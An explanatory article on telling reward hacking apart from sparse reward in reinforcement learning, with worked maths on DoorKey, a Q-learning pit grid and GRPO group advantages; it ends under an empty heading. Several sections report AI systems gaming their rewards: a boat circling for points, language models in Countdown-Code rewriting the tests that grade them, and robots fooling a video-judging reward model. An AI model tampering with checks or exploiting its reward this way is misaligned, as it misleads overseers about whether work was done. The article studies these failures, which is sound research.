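# Reward hacking or sparse reward? Why a low success rate does not prove that the reward is wrong

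## What do "reward hacking" and "sparse reward" mean?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, takes actions in some environment (a video game, a simulated robot, a set of maths problems) and receives a number, the reward, that depends on what happened. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent to collect more reward. Nobody shows the agent how to do the task. The reward is the only description of the task that training uses, so it is natural to suspect the reward when training fails.

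A reward can cause an agent to fail at its task in two ways. In reward hacking, the agent collects plenty of reward by doing something the designer did not want. With a sparse reward, the agent hardly ever collects any, so the algorithm has almost nothing to learn from, even if the reward describes the task perfectly. A designer who finds reward hacking has to change what the reward measures, but if the reward is only sparse, it may be enough to help the agent reach it.

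### A key, a door and a goal

A small grid world called DoorKey can illustrate the terms. According to Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, the documentation page for the task, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and get to a green square. It can turn left or right, step forward, pick something up, or toggle the object in front of it, which is how it opens the door. Each attempt, called an episode, ends when the agent reaches the green square or runs out of steps.

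The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. Usually this is a neural network that takes in what the agent observes and puts out a probability for each action. The return is the total reward from one episode. Many algorithms discount it, which means that later rewards count for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where $\gamma = 0.99$, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to get it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. Discounting therefore favours reaching the reward in fewer steps.

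At the start of training, the network has not yet learned anything about keys or doors, and the agent wanders. The agent can only learn from what it has tried, so it has to explore by sometimes taking actions other than the one it currently rates highest. A common but crude method is to take a random action a small fraction of the time.

The true objective is whatever the designer wants done, which here is reaching the green square. The success rate is the share of episodes in which that happens, and it needs its own count, separate from the reward. The number that training actually uses is the proxy reward. In DoorKey a failed episode gets 0 and a successful one gets

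$$1 - 0.9 \times \frac{\text{steps used}}{\text{steps allowed}}$$

so an agent that arrives with half its steps left gets 0.55.

One objective can have several proxies. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) describes a version of DoorKey with a denser reward, which gives 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.4 for unlocking the door, 1 for reaching the goal, and small amounts for moving towards the next target (negative for moving away). Success means the same thing in both versions, but the same behaviour can earn different returns. An agent that gets through the door and then sits in a corner has a return of 0 under the original reward and about 0.6 under the denser one.

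### High score, no finish

A well-known case of reward hacking comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. They trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the goal is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives no points for progress around the course. Players score by hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that the score would be a good enough measure of how well the agent raced.

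Instead of completing the course, the boat-racing agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, but it still scored about 20 percent more on average than human players. It could not have scored as much by completing the course normally.

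Reward hacking is gaining proxy reward through behaviour that fails the true objective. The lagoon strategy is hopeless for finishing races, but it earns a lot of the proxy reward the algorithm was maximising, so the algorithm worked as intended. Similar cases have kept appearing in the decade since. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of AI systems finding solutions that surprised their developers, many of them loopholes of this sort.

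### How good does a proxy have to be?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal definition. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$ under the true reward and $J_2(\pi)$ for its expected return under the proxy. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

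A proxy reward is hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house. The true reward is one point for each of three rooms cleaned: attic, bedroom and kitchen. If the robot can only choose a fixed set of rooms to clean, a proxy that leaves out the kitchen is unhackable, because the proxy and the true reward never rank two choices in opposite orders. A proxy that also leaves out the bedroom is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

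But even the first proxy fails when policies can be random. Suppose one robot always cleans just the kitchen, while another cleans the whole house one time in six and otherwise does nothing. The first averages 1 true point and 0 proxy points, and the second averages half a true point and a third of a proxy point, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher.

This applies beyond the example. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all stochastic policies (those that may choose at random), a proxy is unhackable only if either the proxy or the true reward is trivial, giving every policy the same expected return, or if the two rewards rank all policies identically. Their abstract mentions only the first case, in which one reward is constant. The second case doesn't make a designer's task easier, because such a proxy is as good as the true reward.

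If policies can remember a coin flip, a short argument shows that two nontrivial rewards that form an unhackable pair must rank all policies the same way. Because the pair is unhackable, some policy is best under both rewards and some policy is worst under both. A mixture of the two plays the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst otherwise, choosing at the start of each episode. As $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1, both expected returns rise linearly from worst to best. For any other policy, one mixture matches its expected return on the true reward and one matches it on the proxy. If these mixtures differed, any mixture between them would beat the policy on one reward and lose to it on the other, so the pair would be hackable. The two mixtures must therefore be the same for every policy, which means the two rewards give the same ranking. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result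 for policies without memory, using a longer argument, and show that considering only near-optimal policies does not avoid it. More interesting unhackable proxies are guaranteed to exist only when the set of policies is finite, like the robot's fixed choices.

This standard is so strict that even the original DoorKey reward, which few people would call broken, fails it if the objective is to reach the square as often as possible. A policy that always arrives on the last permitted step has a success rate of 100 percent and an average return of 0.1. A policy that arrives after a tenth of the permitted steps, but only in half the episodes, has a success rate of 50 percent and an average return of about 0.46. The reward therefore ranks the less reliable policy higher.

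A misspecified reward is one that ranks some policies differently from the true objective. Nearly every practical reward is misspecified in this sense, so misspecification alone can't explain why one training run failed and another succeeded. For most purposes, it is more useful to apply a looser test and call a reward correct if the agent can earn it only by doing the task. DoorKey's reward passes this test, but the CoastRunners score does not.

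### A loophole is not yet an exploit

Saying that a reward is misspecified is different from saying that the agent exploits it or that the agent cannot learn from it. Misspecification is a mismatch between the reward and the objective, and it exists before training starts. Exploitation is something a particular agent does in a particular run. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and experiments support this.

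Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, deliberately built nine misspecified proxy rewards for an Atari game and simulations of traffic, epidemic policy and blood glucose control. The true reward fell under five of the nine as the agents' capacity increased. In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a highway. The objective was a short average commute, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged, slowing the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks hacked the same proxy by stopping the car on the ramp permanently, which kept the far more numerous highway cars moving fast but left the stopped car's passengers stuck.

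A more recent study, *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), gave language models an arithmetic puzzle in which they had to combine given numbers to reach a target. One program file contained the puzzle and another contained the test that checked the answer. The models could rewrite both. The proxy reward was 1 if the test passed. The true reward, which was not used in training, was 1 if the answer solved the original puzzle. The researchers counted an attempt as hacking when the proxy reward was 1 and the true reward was 0. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat. The other six got better at arithmetic, even though they could rewrite the files throughout training.

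That restraint was fragile. Khalifa and colleagues also tried training models first on about 15,600 worked examples, about 1.2 percent of which contained cheating. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had needed this extra training before it would cheat, did so in over 96 percent of its final test attempts. So whether an agent exploits a loophole depends partly on what it was already inclined to do, and a run without cheating is weak evidence that the reward has no loophole.

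People who work with language models also use "reward hacking" to describe a trained model cheating on a task, for instance by editing the tests its code is supposed to pass, even though there may be no reward at that point. This behaviour may come from a misspecified reward in training, but it can also come from other sources, such as training on text about cheating, so the behaviour alone does not prove that the reward was misspecified. From here on, "reward hacking" has the training sense unless stated otherwise.

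### Sparse for which agent?

Murphy describes sparse reward as a problem that arises even when "the reward function is correct". The reward is zero for almost all states and actions, so the agent gets feedback only on the rare occasions when it reaches the goal by chance. In *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) define sparsity as a property of the task. Reward density is the share of all possible transitions (a state, an action and the state that follows) that give more than the base reward, which is usually zero. The reward is sparse if that share is far below 1.

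They then show that this number is a poor guide to difficulty. Their test map has 101 transitions, 3 of which lead to the goal, for a density of about 3 percent. They disabled up to four of the unrewarded transitions, one after another. Each removal raised the density slightly because there were fewer transitions to divide by, yet an agent exploring at random reached the goal less often. The density counts every possible transition equally, regardless of how likely the agent is to make it.

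Learning depends on how likely the agent is to get the reward, so a better definition of sparsity includes the policy. A reward is sparse if it is the same, usually zero, for almost everything the current policy does. The learning algorithm needs differences in reward among the things the agent is likely to try (the reward variance), and it can't use a reward that exists only in parts of the environment the agent never visits. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent exploring at random in a key-door-goal task may never get the reward within a feasible amount of training. The same reward function is not sparse for an agent that already knows how to find the key and open the door, because that agent gets the reward regularly.

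The same is true of a language model that gets 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) points out that if the model starts out giving the right answer almost no probability, it may never produce that answer and so never receive a learning signal. The same scoring rule gives plenty of information to a model that gets half the problems right.

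*Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a video-generating model trained to solve visual puzzles, with a reward of 1 for a solved puzzle and 0 otherwise. On mazes, 1,000 training steps raised its success rate from 66.1 to 72.9 percent. On FlowFree, a harder puzzle, the rate went from 2.4 to 2.5 percent. This pattern is what we would expect under the policy-dependent definition, although the starting rate may not fully explain the difference because the puzzles are not the same.

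FlowFree is an example of a signal-limited failure, in which return and success are both low because the reward is too rare, flat or noisy to learn from. In CoastRunners, success was low but return was very high. A reward can still be wrong when the failure is signal-limited. For example, a model in Countdown-Code that was too weak to solve the puzzles and never tried to tamper with the test would get zero on every attempt and learn nothing, even though the reward has a large loophole.

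## What does a low success rate tell us on its own?

Two training runs can have similarly low success rates and need opposite repairs. In one of the DoorKey runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the reward function gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles, which earned plenty of reward, and it solved the task in only about 5 percent of episodes. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained to fix real software bugs. Only about 5 percent of its attempts passed any test. Its average reward was flat, at about 0.20 early in the run and 0.18 when the run stopped, so the model had found hardly any way to earn more reward, either by fixing bugs or by doing something else.

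*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that if we judge a reward by training an agent on it and watching what the agent does, we may reject a reward that matches the user's wishes perfectly, because the learning algorithm failed to optimise it.

### Two measurements and four outcomes

Measuring the return as well as the success rate gives four possible outcomes:

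| | High true success | Low true success |
|---|---|---|
| High return | Working as intended | Reward hacking |
| Low return | Success that the reward fails to credit | Signal-limited failure |

A low success rate puts a run in the right-hand column but gives no indication of the row.

*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of table to sort failures in robot learning. The robots started with random movements and tried to learn 40 tasks, such as opening a drawer. The only reward was an AI model's estimate of progress from video of the robot. The researchers then compared these estimates with what the robots had actually achieved.

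When GPT-5 or a Gemini model supplied the estimates, most failures were reward hacking. The robots learned to position the camera or the objects so that the model wrongly rated the task as a success. With SOLE-R1, a model the researchers trained for the job, failures were more often signal-limited. From success rates alone, we can tell that SOLE-R1 was the better source of reward (robots reached at least 50 percent success on 24 tasks with it, against 7 with GPT-5), but not that its remaining failures were of a different kind.

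Schroeder and colleagues shifted failures from one kind to the other by changing how they trained SOLE-R1. When they trained a version to give progress scores without written reasoning, its rewards became flatter and noisier, and more of the failures were signal-limited. When they left out realistic footage of robots failing, the model gave inflated scores to situations that merely looked close to success, and reward hacking increased. Someone who saw only a falling success rate would not know which change to undo.

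The top right cell sometimes calls for a fix to the environment instead of a new reward function. Dharna and colleagues distinguish cases where the scoring rule is flawed from cases where the rule is reasonable but the agent exploits a bug in its environment. Only a flawed rule needs revising, although the boundary between the two kinds of case is fuzzy.

The bottom left cell is for an agent that does the task but doesn't get the reward, for instance because a verifier rejects correct work. This state is probably unstable, because the algorithm does not reinforce successes that get no reward. The agent may therefore lose the skill and end up with a low success rate as well.

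Even a high or rising success rate can hide an increase in one kind of failure, because it averages over all attempts. *CriticHack* (2026) reports robot training in which success rose while the robot also handled the wrong object more often. Most early failures made little progress and scored low. Picking up the wrong object looked like progress and scored higher, so training replaced some early failures with successes and others with attempts that handled the wrong object.

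The table also doesn't define a high return. A useful comparison is the return that an honest success would earn. The CoastRunners boat easily exceeded that, since it outscored human players without finishing the race. An average reward of 0.18 is hard to interpret without knowing the reward for fixing a bug.

### What the success rate does to the odds

Bayes' rule makes the limits of a success rate precise. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the agent is exploiting a flaw in the reward, and $S$ the hypothesis that the reward is too rare, flat or noisy to learn from. For any evidence $E$,

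$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(S \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(S)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid S)}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how much better one hypothesis predicts the evidence than the other. The following numbers are invented, and for now $H$ and $S$ are the only possible causes:

| Invented probabilities | $H$: exploited flaw | $S$: too little signal |
|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 0.30 | 0.70 |
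| Low success, under this hypothesis | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| High return, given low success | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Low return, given low success | 0.10 | 0.95 |

A low success rate is equally likely under reward hacking and sparse reward, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Measuring the success rate therefore leaves the probability that the agent is exploiting a flaw in the reward at 30 percent, no matter how many episodes the measurement includes.

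A high return has a likelihood ratio of $0.90/0.05 = 18$, which raises the odds of an exploited flaw from 3:7 to 54:7, or a probability of about 89 percent. A low return would reduce the probability to about 4 percent. The return is imperfect evidence in this example because, in real runs, an agent may discover an exploit so late that its average return is still low, or small incidental rewards may make a run that learned nothing look better than it was.

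All this assumes that low success is equally likely under both hypotheses, which may not be true. If low success had a probability of 0.9 under $H$ and 0.6 under $S$, seeing it would raise the probability of an exploited flaw from 30 to 39 percent. So a success rate can provide some evidence, but usually not much compared with the return.

A run's success rate over time can reveal more than its final value. Skalse and colleagues describe a pattern from earlier experiments in which the true return first rises with the proxy, then suddenly collapses while the proxy keeps rising. A run that never had enough signal doesn't show that early rise. But unstable training can also destroy a skill, so a collapse in success is ambiguous without the proxy curve.

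How common each cause is in similar tasks also matters. Irpan (2018), writing about simulated robots and games, called reward hacking "the exception". In his experience, agents much more often settled into a mediocre habit because they had explored badly. One simulated runner ended up moving forward while lying on its back. He guessed that it had learned early on to fall forward, then to flip over, and that from there it was easier to learn to push itself along upside down than to get up and run. His experience is a reasonable starting point for similar tasks, but not for the robots that got their rewards from GPT-5, whose failures were mainly reward hacking.

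Real runs can also fail for more than two reasons. Irpan trained an agent to balance a pendulum, a tiny problem with a smooth and helpful reward. He ran it ten times, changing only the random seed (the number that fixes the run's chance events), and three runs failed. He wrote that when his reinforcement learning code does no better than random, he can't tell whether the cause is a bug, bad settings or bad luck. All of these usually produce a low return and low success, just as a sparse reward does. For the bug-fixing run, *What Broke & Why* gives two causes besides the rarity of success: there were only about 280 training problems, and a single reward at the end could not show which of roughly ten commands had mattered.

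### A low return does not clear the reward

When an agent fails for lack of reward signal, the reward may still have a loophole that the agent never tried, and the reward itself can be the reason the signal is missing. Schroeder and colleagues reviewed 100 robot attempts by hand and sorted the errors of each reward model. The largest category of SOLE-R1's errors, at 34 percent, was missed brief events, such as a first contact or the release of a latch. Another 29 percent were cases where the camera views left it unclear what had happened, such as whether the robot had grasped an object. SOLE-R1 tended to give low scores when the evidence was unclear, which made it hard to exploit but meant that a robot could make real progress and get no reward. Training such a robot for longer may not help, because part of the problem is that the reward does not register its progress.

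### The pit that pays

A small teaching example allows an exact diagnosis. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) presents a browser tool for undergraduates in which an agent learns to cross a 5×5 grid from the top left corner to a goal in the bottom right. Two cells are walls and two are pits. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, entering a pit gives −10, and either one ends the episode. Every other step gives −0.1. The discount factor is 0.95.

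The agent uses Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating the discounted reward that will follow each move from each cell. The agent usually makes the move with the highest estimate, but 30 percent of the time it picks a move at random. Students can edit the rewards, and Jueng suggests changing the reward for a pit from −10 to 5. The agent then heads for a pit, as it also does if they set the reward to 20.

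To see the difference, suppose an episode ends on step $n$ with a final reward $R$. The $n-1$ earlier steps cost 0.1 each, and the discounted return is

$$V = -0.1\left(1 + 0.95 + \dots + 0.95^{\,n-2}\right) + 0.95^{\,n-1}R = -2 + (R+2)\,0.95^{\,n-1}.$$

The $-2$ is what an agent would get by pacing back and forth forever, since $0.1/(1-0.95) = 2$. The shortest route to the goal takes 8 steps, so it is worth $-2 + 12 \times 0.95^7 = 6.38$. The nearest pit is 4 steps away and is worth $-2 + (R+2) \times 0.95^3$. This gives the following returns:

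| Behaviour | Pit gives −10 | Pit gives 5 | Pit gives 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the goal | 6.38 | 6.38 | 6.38 |
| Pace forever | −2.00 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Go straight to the nearest pit | −8.86 | 4.00 | 16.86 |

The goal is still the better choice when the pit reward is 5, but the pit is better when it is 20. The two are equally good when $(R+2) \times 0.95^3 = 12 \times 0.95^7$, so the threshold is $R = 12 \times 0.95^4 - 2 = 7.774$. One of the shortest routes to the goal passes right next to a pit. An agent standing there can step in and collect $R$ immediately, or walk five more steps to the goal, which is worth 7.774 from that cell.

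Jueng found the same threshold numerically using value iteration, which calculates the best possible policy when the rules of the environment are fully known. The trained agents ended in a pit in all 10 seeds at both a reward of 5 and a reward of 20, but they were following the best policy only at 20.

The success rate is zero in both cases, but we can tell them apart by comparing the return with the 6.38 that an honest success would earn. The agent gets about 63 percent of that amount when the pit reward is 5, and more than two and a half times that amount when it is 20. The table also shows how a flaw can stay hidden. An agent that paced forever would get −2 in all three columns, so its returns wouldn't show what the pit was worth.

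### Is the agent in the 5-point pit hacking its reward?

Jueng says the reward is not wrong in this case, and he warns teachers against saying it is, a mistake he admits he made at first. The reward as written still favours the goal, but the agent fails to optimise it. The pit is closer than the goal and ends the episode, so the agent settles for it before discovering anything better. Jueng calls this an exploration failure and reserves "reward misspecification" for the case where the pit gives a reward of 20.

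He is right about what the best policy would do. To Irpan, "reward hacking" implies a clever solution that earns more than the intended one. Since 4.00 is less than 6.38, his understanding of the term supports the same conclusion.

But the 5-point reward does reward an outcome that the designer wanted to penalise, so it fails even the loose test of a correct reward, that the agent can earn it only by doing the task. If the original reward represents what the designer wants, then pacing (−2.00) is better than falling into the pit (−8.86), but under the 5-point reward the pit (4.00) scores higher than pacing (−2.00). Skalse and colleagues' definition requires only one such reversed pair, so the 5-point reward is hackable. The agent's behaviour also fits the usual description of reward hacking, and arguably Dharna and colleagues' wording, an "effective but unintended way to obtain reward".

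Blaming exploration alone is also a problem. Under the original rewards, Jueng trained agents that moved at random 5, 30 or 100 percent of the time, and agents at all three settings eventually found the best route. So 30 percent was enough exploration until the pit gave a positive reward. The original penalty of −10 probably helped the agent explore, because an agent that learns to avoid the pit survives longer in later episodes and gets further across the grid. When falling in earns a reward of 5 instead, the agent learns to do it again. Jueng reports that 100 percent of training episodes ended in a pit at this reward, which left the agent practically no chance to learn the goal's reward.

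Both diagnoses are therefore partly right, and they suggest different repairs. Restoring the penalty should work whether the pit's reward is 5 or 20, but more exploration should work only if it is 5. A fully random agent's movements don't depend on the pit's reward, so it would reach the goal about as often as Jueng's fully random agents did under the original rewards. Given enough episodes, Q-learning should then learn that the goal is worth more than a pit with a reward of 5. With a reward of 20, the same experience would only strengthen the agent's preference for the pit.

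Jueng's verdict also depends on the discount factor. If it were 0.85 instead of 0.95, the 5-point pit would be worth 2.81 and the goal 2.75, so the best policy would be to go to the pit, even though the rewards had not changed. Practitioners often adjust the discount factor to improve training, and in this grid doing so could turn an exploration failure into a misspecified optimum.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider Skalse and colleagues' standard too restrictive. Their definition distinguishes reward hacking by a particular policy from the hackability of the proxy itself. They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic task, and require the proxy and true rewards to be positively correlated under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. The proxy is hackable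 only if a policy that is optimal for it gets less true reward than the base policy.

Suppose the base policy in the grid usually reaches the goal and seldom enters a pit. The original and 5-point rewards then agree on nearly everything it does, so the correlation is positive. The trained agent does far worse than the base policy under the original reward, so this counts as reward hacking. Yet the 5-point reward is not hackable in this sense, because its best policy goes to the goal. This matches the facts quite well, but the answer depends on the chosen base policy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that an agent can do worse than a good base policy without doing harm. They also object to the pairwise definition, because showing that a reward is hackable does not show whether the resulting policy is harmful. They propose setting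 the threshold between benefit and harm at the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the agent.

### Judging a reward by its best policy or by its whole ranking

Knowing what the policy that earns the most reward would do helps us decide whether to keep training. If it would do the task, better exploration or a better algorithm can in principle fix the failure, but if it would do something else, better optimisation is likely to make things worse.

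Nobody can calculate the best policy for most real tasks. One substitute is to find or build a policy that succeeds and check how much reward it gets. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes such a check on rewards learned from tens of thousands of human-style comparisons between pairs of behaviours. Policies trained on these rewards did much worse at the true task than policies trained on the true reward, but the learned rewards consistently scored them higher. Poor training could not explain the failures, because the algorithm had found policies that scored highly on the learned reward.

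In Jueng's grid, a hand-written route to the goal would be enough for this check. The route scores 6.38, while the trained agent scores 4.00 when the pit's reward is 5 and 16.86 when it is 20. The check is more reliable when it shows a fault in the reward than when it doesn't. If an agent in the 20-point grid were stuck pacing, it would score −2, the route would beat it, and the reward would wrongly look fine.

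The whole ranking matters when the agent does not reach the best policy, or when the best policy stops being available. Skalse and colleagues chose their definition partly because real training often stops short of an optimal policy. Gleave and colleagues illustrate the second case with three outcomes. A user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent's reward ranks A first, then C, then B. The agent goes to A, so the error does not show. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, which the user likes least.

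The 5-point pit has this structure, with the goal as A, pacing as B and the pit as C. A perfectly trained agent would walk to the goal every time, but if the corridor to the goal were blocked, it would choose the pit. A designer who looked only at its 100 percent success rate would not know this.

As the pit reward rises, the ranking of these three behaviours goes wrong well before the best policy does. When the pit reward is −2, the formula for the pit gives −2, the same as pacing. Below that, all three behaviours are in the right order. Between −2 and 7.774, the goal still comes first but the pit beats pacing. So a designer who forgot to penalise the pit, leaving its reward at 0, would have the wrong ranking. Irpan retells a colleague's story about this kind of mistake. An agent was learning to navigate a room, and walking out of bounds ended the episode without a penalty. Negative reward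 was plentiful and positive reward was hard to get, so the agent learned to leave as quickly as possible.

Almost every practical reward fails when judged on its whole ranking of policies. An alternative is to compare only a finite list of policies, for which Skalse and colleagues proved that more interesting unhackable proxies exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions of that theorem. Under the corrected conditions, the policies' visit counts, meaning how often each policy is expected to take each action in each state, must not all lie on a single line. For the three behaviours in the grid, a pit reward of exactly −2 is an unhackable proxy because it ties the pit with pacing but never puts them in the wrong order.

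Skalse and colleagues also suggest weighting the reversed pairs by how likely training is to encounter them. Some reversals involve behaviour too elaborate for any agent to find by chance. The reversal in the 5-point grid involves wandering and falling into a pit four steps from the start, which an untrained agent is likely to do in its first few episodes.

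## Why can a correct reward give an agent nothing to learn from?

Suppose an agent correctly receives a reward of 1 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, it still gets the reward occasionally, but learning can stall because training pushes the agent towards success less strongly when its success rate is lower. The reward is simple enough that we can calculate the strength of this push.

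### The gradient for a success-or-nothing reward

Many learning algorithms, including the usual ones for language models, follow a policy gradient, which means they change the policy network's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. The policy produces output $y$, which could be an answer or a whole episode, with probability $\pi_\theta(y)$. Because the reward is 1 or 0, the expected reward is $p$, the probability of success.

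Each output has a score vector, $s(y) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$, the gradient of its log-probability. It gives the direction in which to move the parameters to make that output more likely. Only successes contribute to the expected reward, so

$$\nabla_\theta\, p = \sum_{y \text{ succeeds}} \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y) = \sum_{y \text{ succeeds}} \pi_\theta(y)\, s(y) = p\,\bar{s}_+,$$

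where $\bar{s}_+$ is the average score vector of the successes. Let $\bar{s}_-$ be the average for the failures. Probabilities always add up to 1, so making some outputs more likely makes others less likely, and the scores average out to zero over all outputs:

$$p\,\bar{s}_+ + (1-p)\,\bar{s}_- = 0.$$

Now split $p\,\bar{s}_+$ into $p(1-p)\,\bar{s}_+ + p \cdot p\,\bar{s}_+$ and use the second equation to replace the last $p\,\bar{s}_+$ with $-(1-p)\,\bar{s}_-$. This gives

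$$\nabla_\theta\, p = p(1-p)\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-).$$

The difference in brackets is the direction that separates successes from failures. The factor in front, $p(1-p)$, is the variance of the reward. It is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, 0.09 when it succeeds once in ten attempts, and about 0.0001 when it succeeds once in 10,000.

For a language model, the gradient vanishes as $p$ goes to 0, because the difference between the score vectors cannot grow without limit to make up for the shrinking $p$. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) shows that if an answer has $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words) and no single token has a score vector longer than $B$, the difference is at most $2BT$.

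It also vanishes as $p$ goes to 1, but by then there is little left to learn. When $p$ is near 0, the agent can get stuck. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) points out that a policy that always gives the same wrong answer is a stationary point, where the gradient is exactly zero, so gradient updates don't change the policy.

### How long does it take to escape?

The smallest possible case has two actions, one right and one wrong. A softmax, the function that turns a network's raw outputs into probabilities, then reduces to a single adjustable number $z$, as *Ray Interference* (2019) shows in a similar setting:

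$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p).$$

Under gradient flow, which is training with infinitely small steps and an exact gradient, $z$ changes at the rate $dz/dt = p(1-p)$. The success rate therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{dp}{dz} \times \frac{dz}{dt} = p^2(1-p)^2.$$

The small factor appears twice because a rare success makes the gradient small and also makes $p$ respond weakly to a change in $z$. Integrating from a starting value $p_0$ gives the time needed to reach a success rate of one half:

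$$t = \frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{1-p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}.$$

This is about 13 time units when $p_0 = 0.1$, 108 when it is 0.01, 1,013 when it is 0.001 and 10,017 when it is 0.0001. The units are arbitrary, and training a separate number for each action would halve all four values, but the ratios between them would stay the same. For small $p_0$, the time is roughly $1/p_0$.

For most of that wait, the agent would appear to make no progress. If its success rate starts at 0.0001, about 90 percent of the time it needs to reach one half is spent getting to 0.001, where it still fails 999 times in 1,000. Someone who stopped the run at that point would see a flat success curve, even though the reward was correct and only about a tenth of the wait remained.

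The problem is worse in real training, because the algorithm has to estimate the gradient from a limited number of attempts. In the simplest estimate, only successes contribute, each adding its whole score vector. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* describes the result as usually no signal and occasionally "an outsized jump". If the only correct answer has a probability of 0.0001, the standard deviation of a one-attempt estimate is about 100 times its mean.

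### What happens in a group of identical rewards

Most reinforcement learning on maths and code now compares several answers to the same problem. A widely used method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which works like this:

1. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to one problem, choosing its words partly at random so that the answers differ.
2. A verifier gives each answer a reward $r_i$.
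3. The algorithm turns each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

4. It makes every token of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A clipping rule limits the size of the change, and most versions add a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model.
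5. The updated model moves on to new problems.

If two answers out of eight are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 2.65, so a correct answer gets a larger advantage when fewer answers are correct.

But if all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. The formula then divides zero by zero, and according to *SCOPE-RL* (2026), standard implementations set all the advantages to zero. The same happens if all eight are correct. *Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives equations showing that the penalty for drifting still applies, so the parameters may move a little, but none of that movement comes from the reward.

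If the answers are independent and each is correct with probability $p$, the chance that a group gives no signal is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

| Success rate on the problem | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 65.6% | 43.0% | 18.5% |
| 0.01 | 96.1% | 92.3% | 85.1% |
| 0.001 | 99.6% | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| 0.0001 | 99.96% | 99.92% | 99.8% |

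Larger groups help a lot when the model succeeds one time in ten, but hardly at all when it succeeds one time in 10,000. *sGPO* (2026) suggests a group size of about $1/p$ as a rule of thumb, where $p$ is the success rate, which gives one success per group on average. At one success in 10,000, this means sampling 10,000 answers to a single problem, and about 37 percent of the groups would still contain no success.

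Dividing by the standard deviation makes the gradient shrink more slowly as the success rate $p$ falls. The derivation in *Goldilocks RL* has $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ where the plain policy gradient has $p(1-p)$, so at a success rate of 0.0001 the factor is about 0.01 instead of 0.0001. But this is an average over all groups, and nearly all of them contribute zero. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) analyses GRPO on a problem with one right and one wrong response, and shows that the policy does not change until the first group that contains both. With groups of 16 and a success rate of 0.0001, the average wait is about 625 groups.

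*Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) finds that, like GRPO, the related methods REINFORCE and RLOO give the most weight to problems with middling success rates, which can stall progress on hard ones. This doesn't necessarily get better as the model improves. Once the model masters a problem, its groups become all correct, while groups for the hardest problems stay all wrong. *What Broke & Why* describes the useful band in between as shrinking from both ends.

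### How common are groups without signal?

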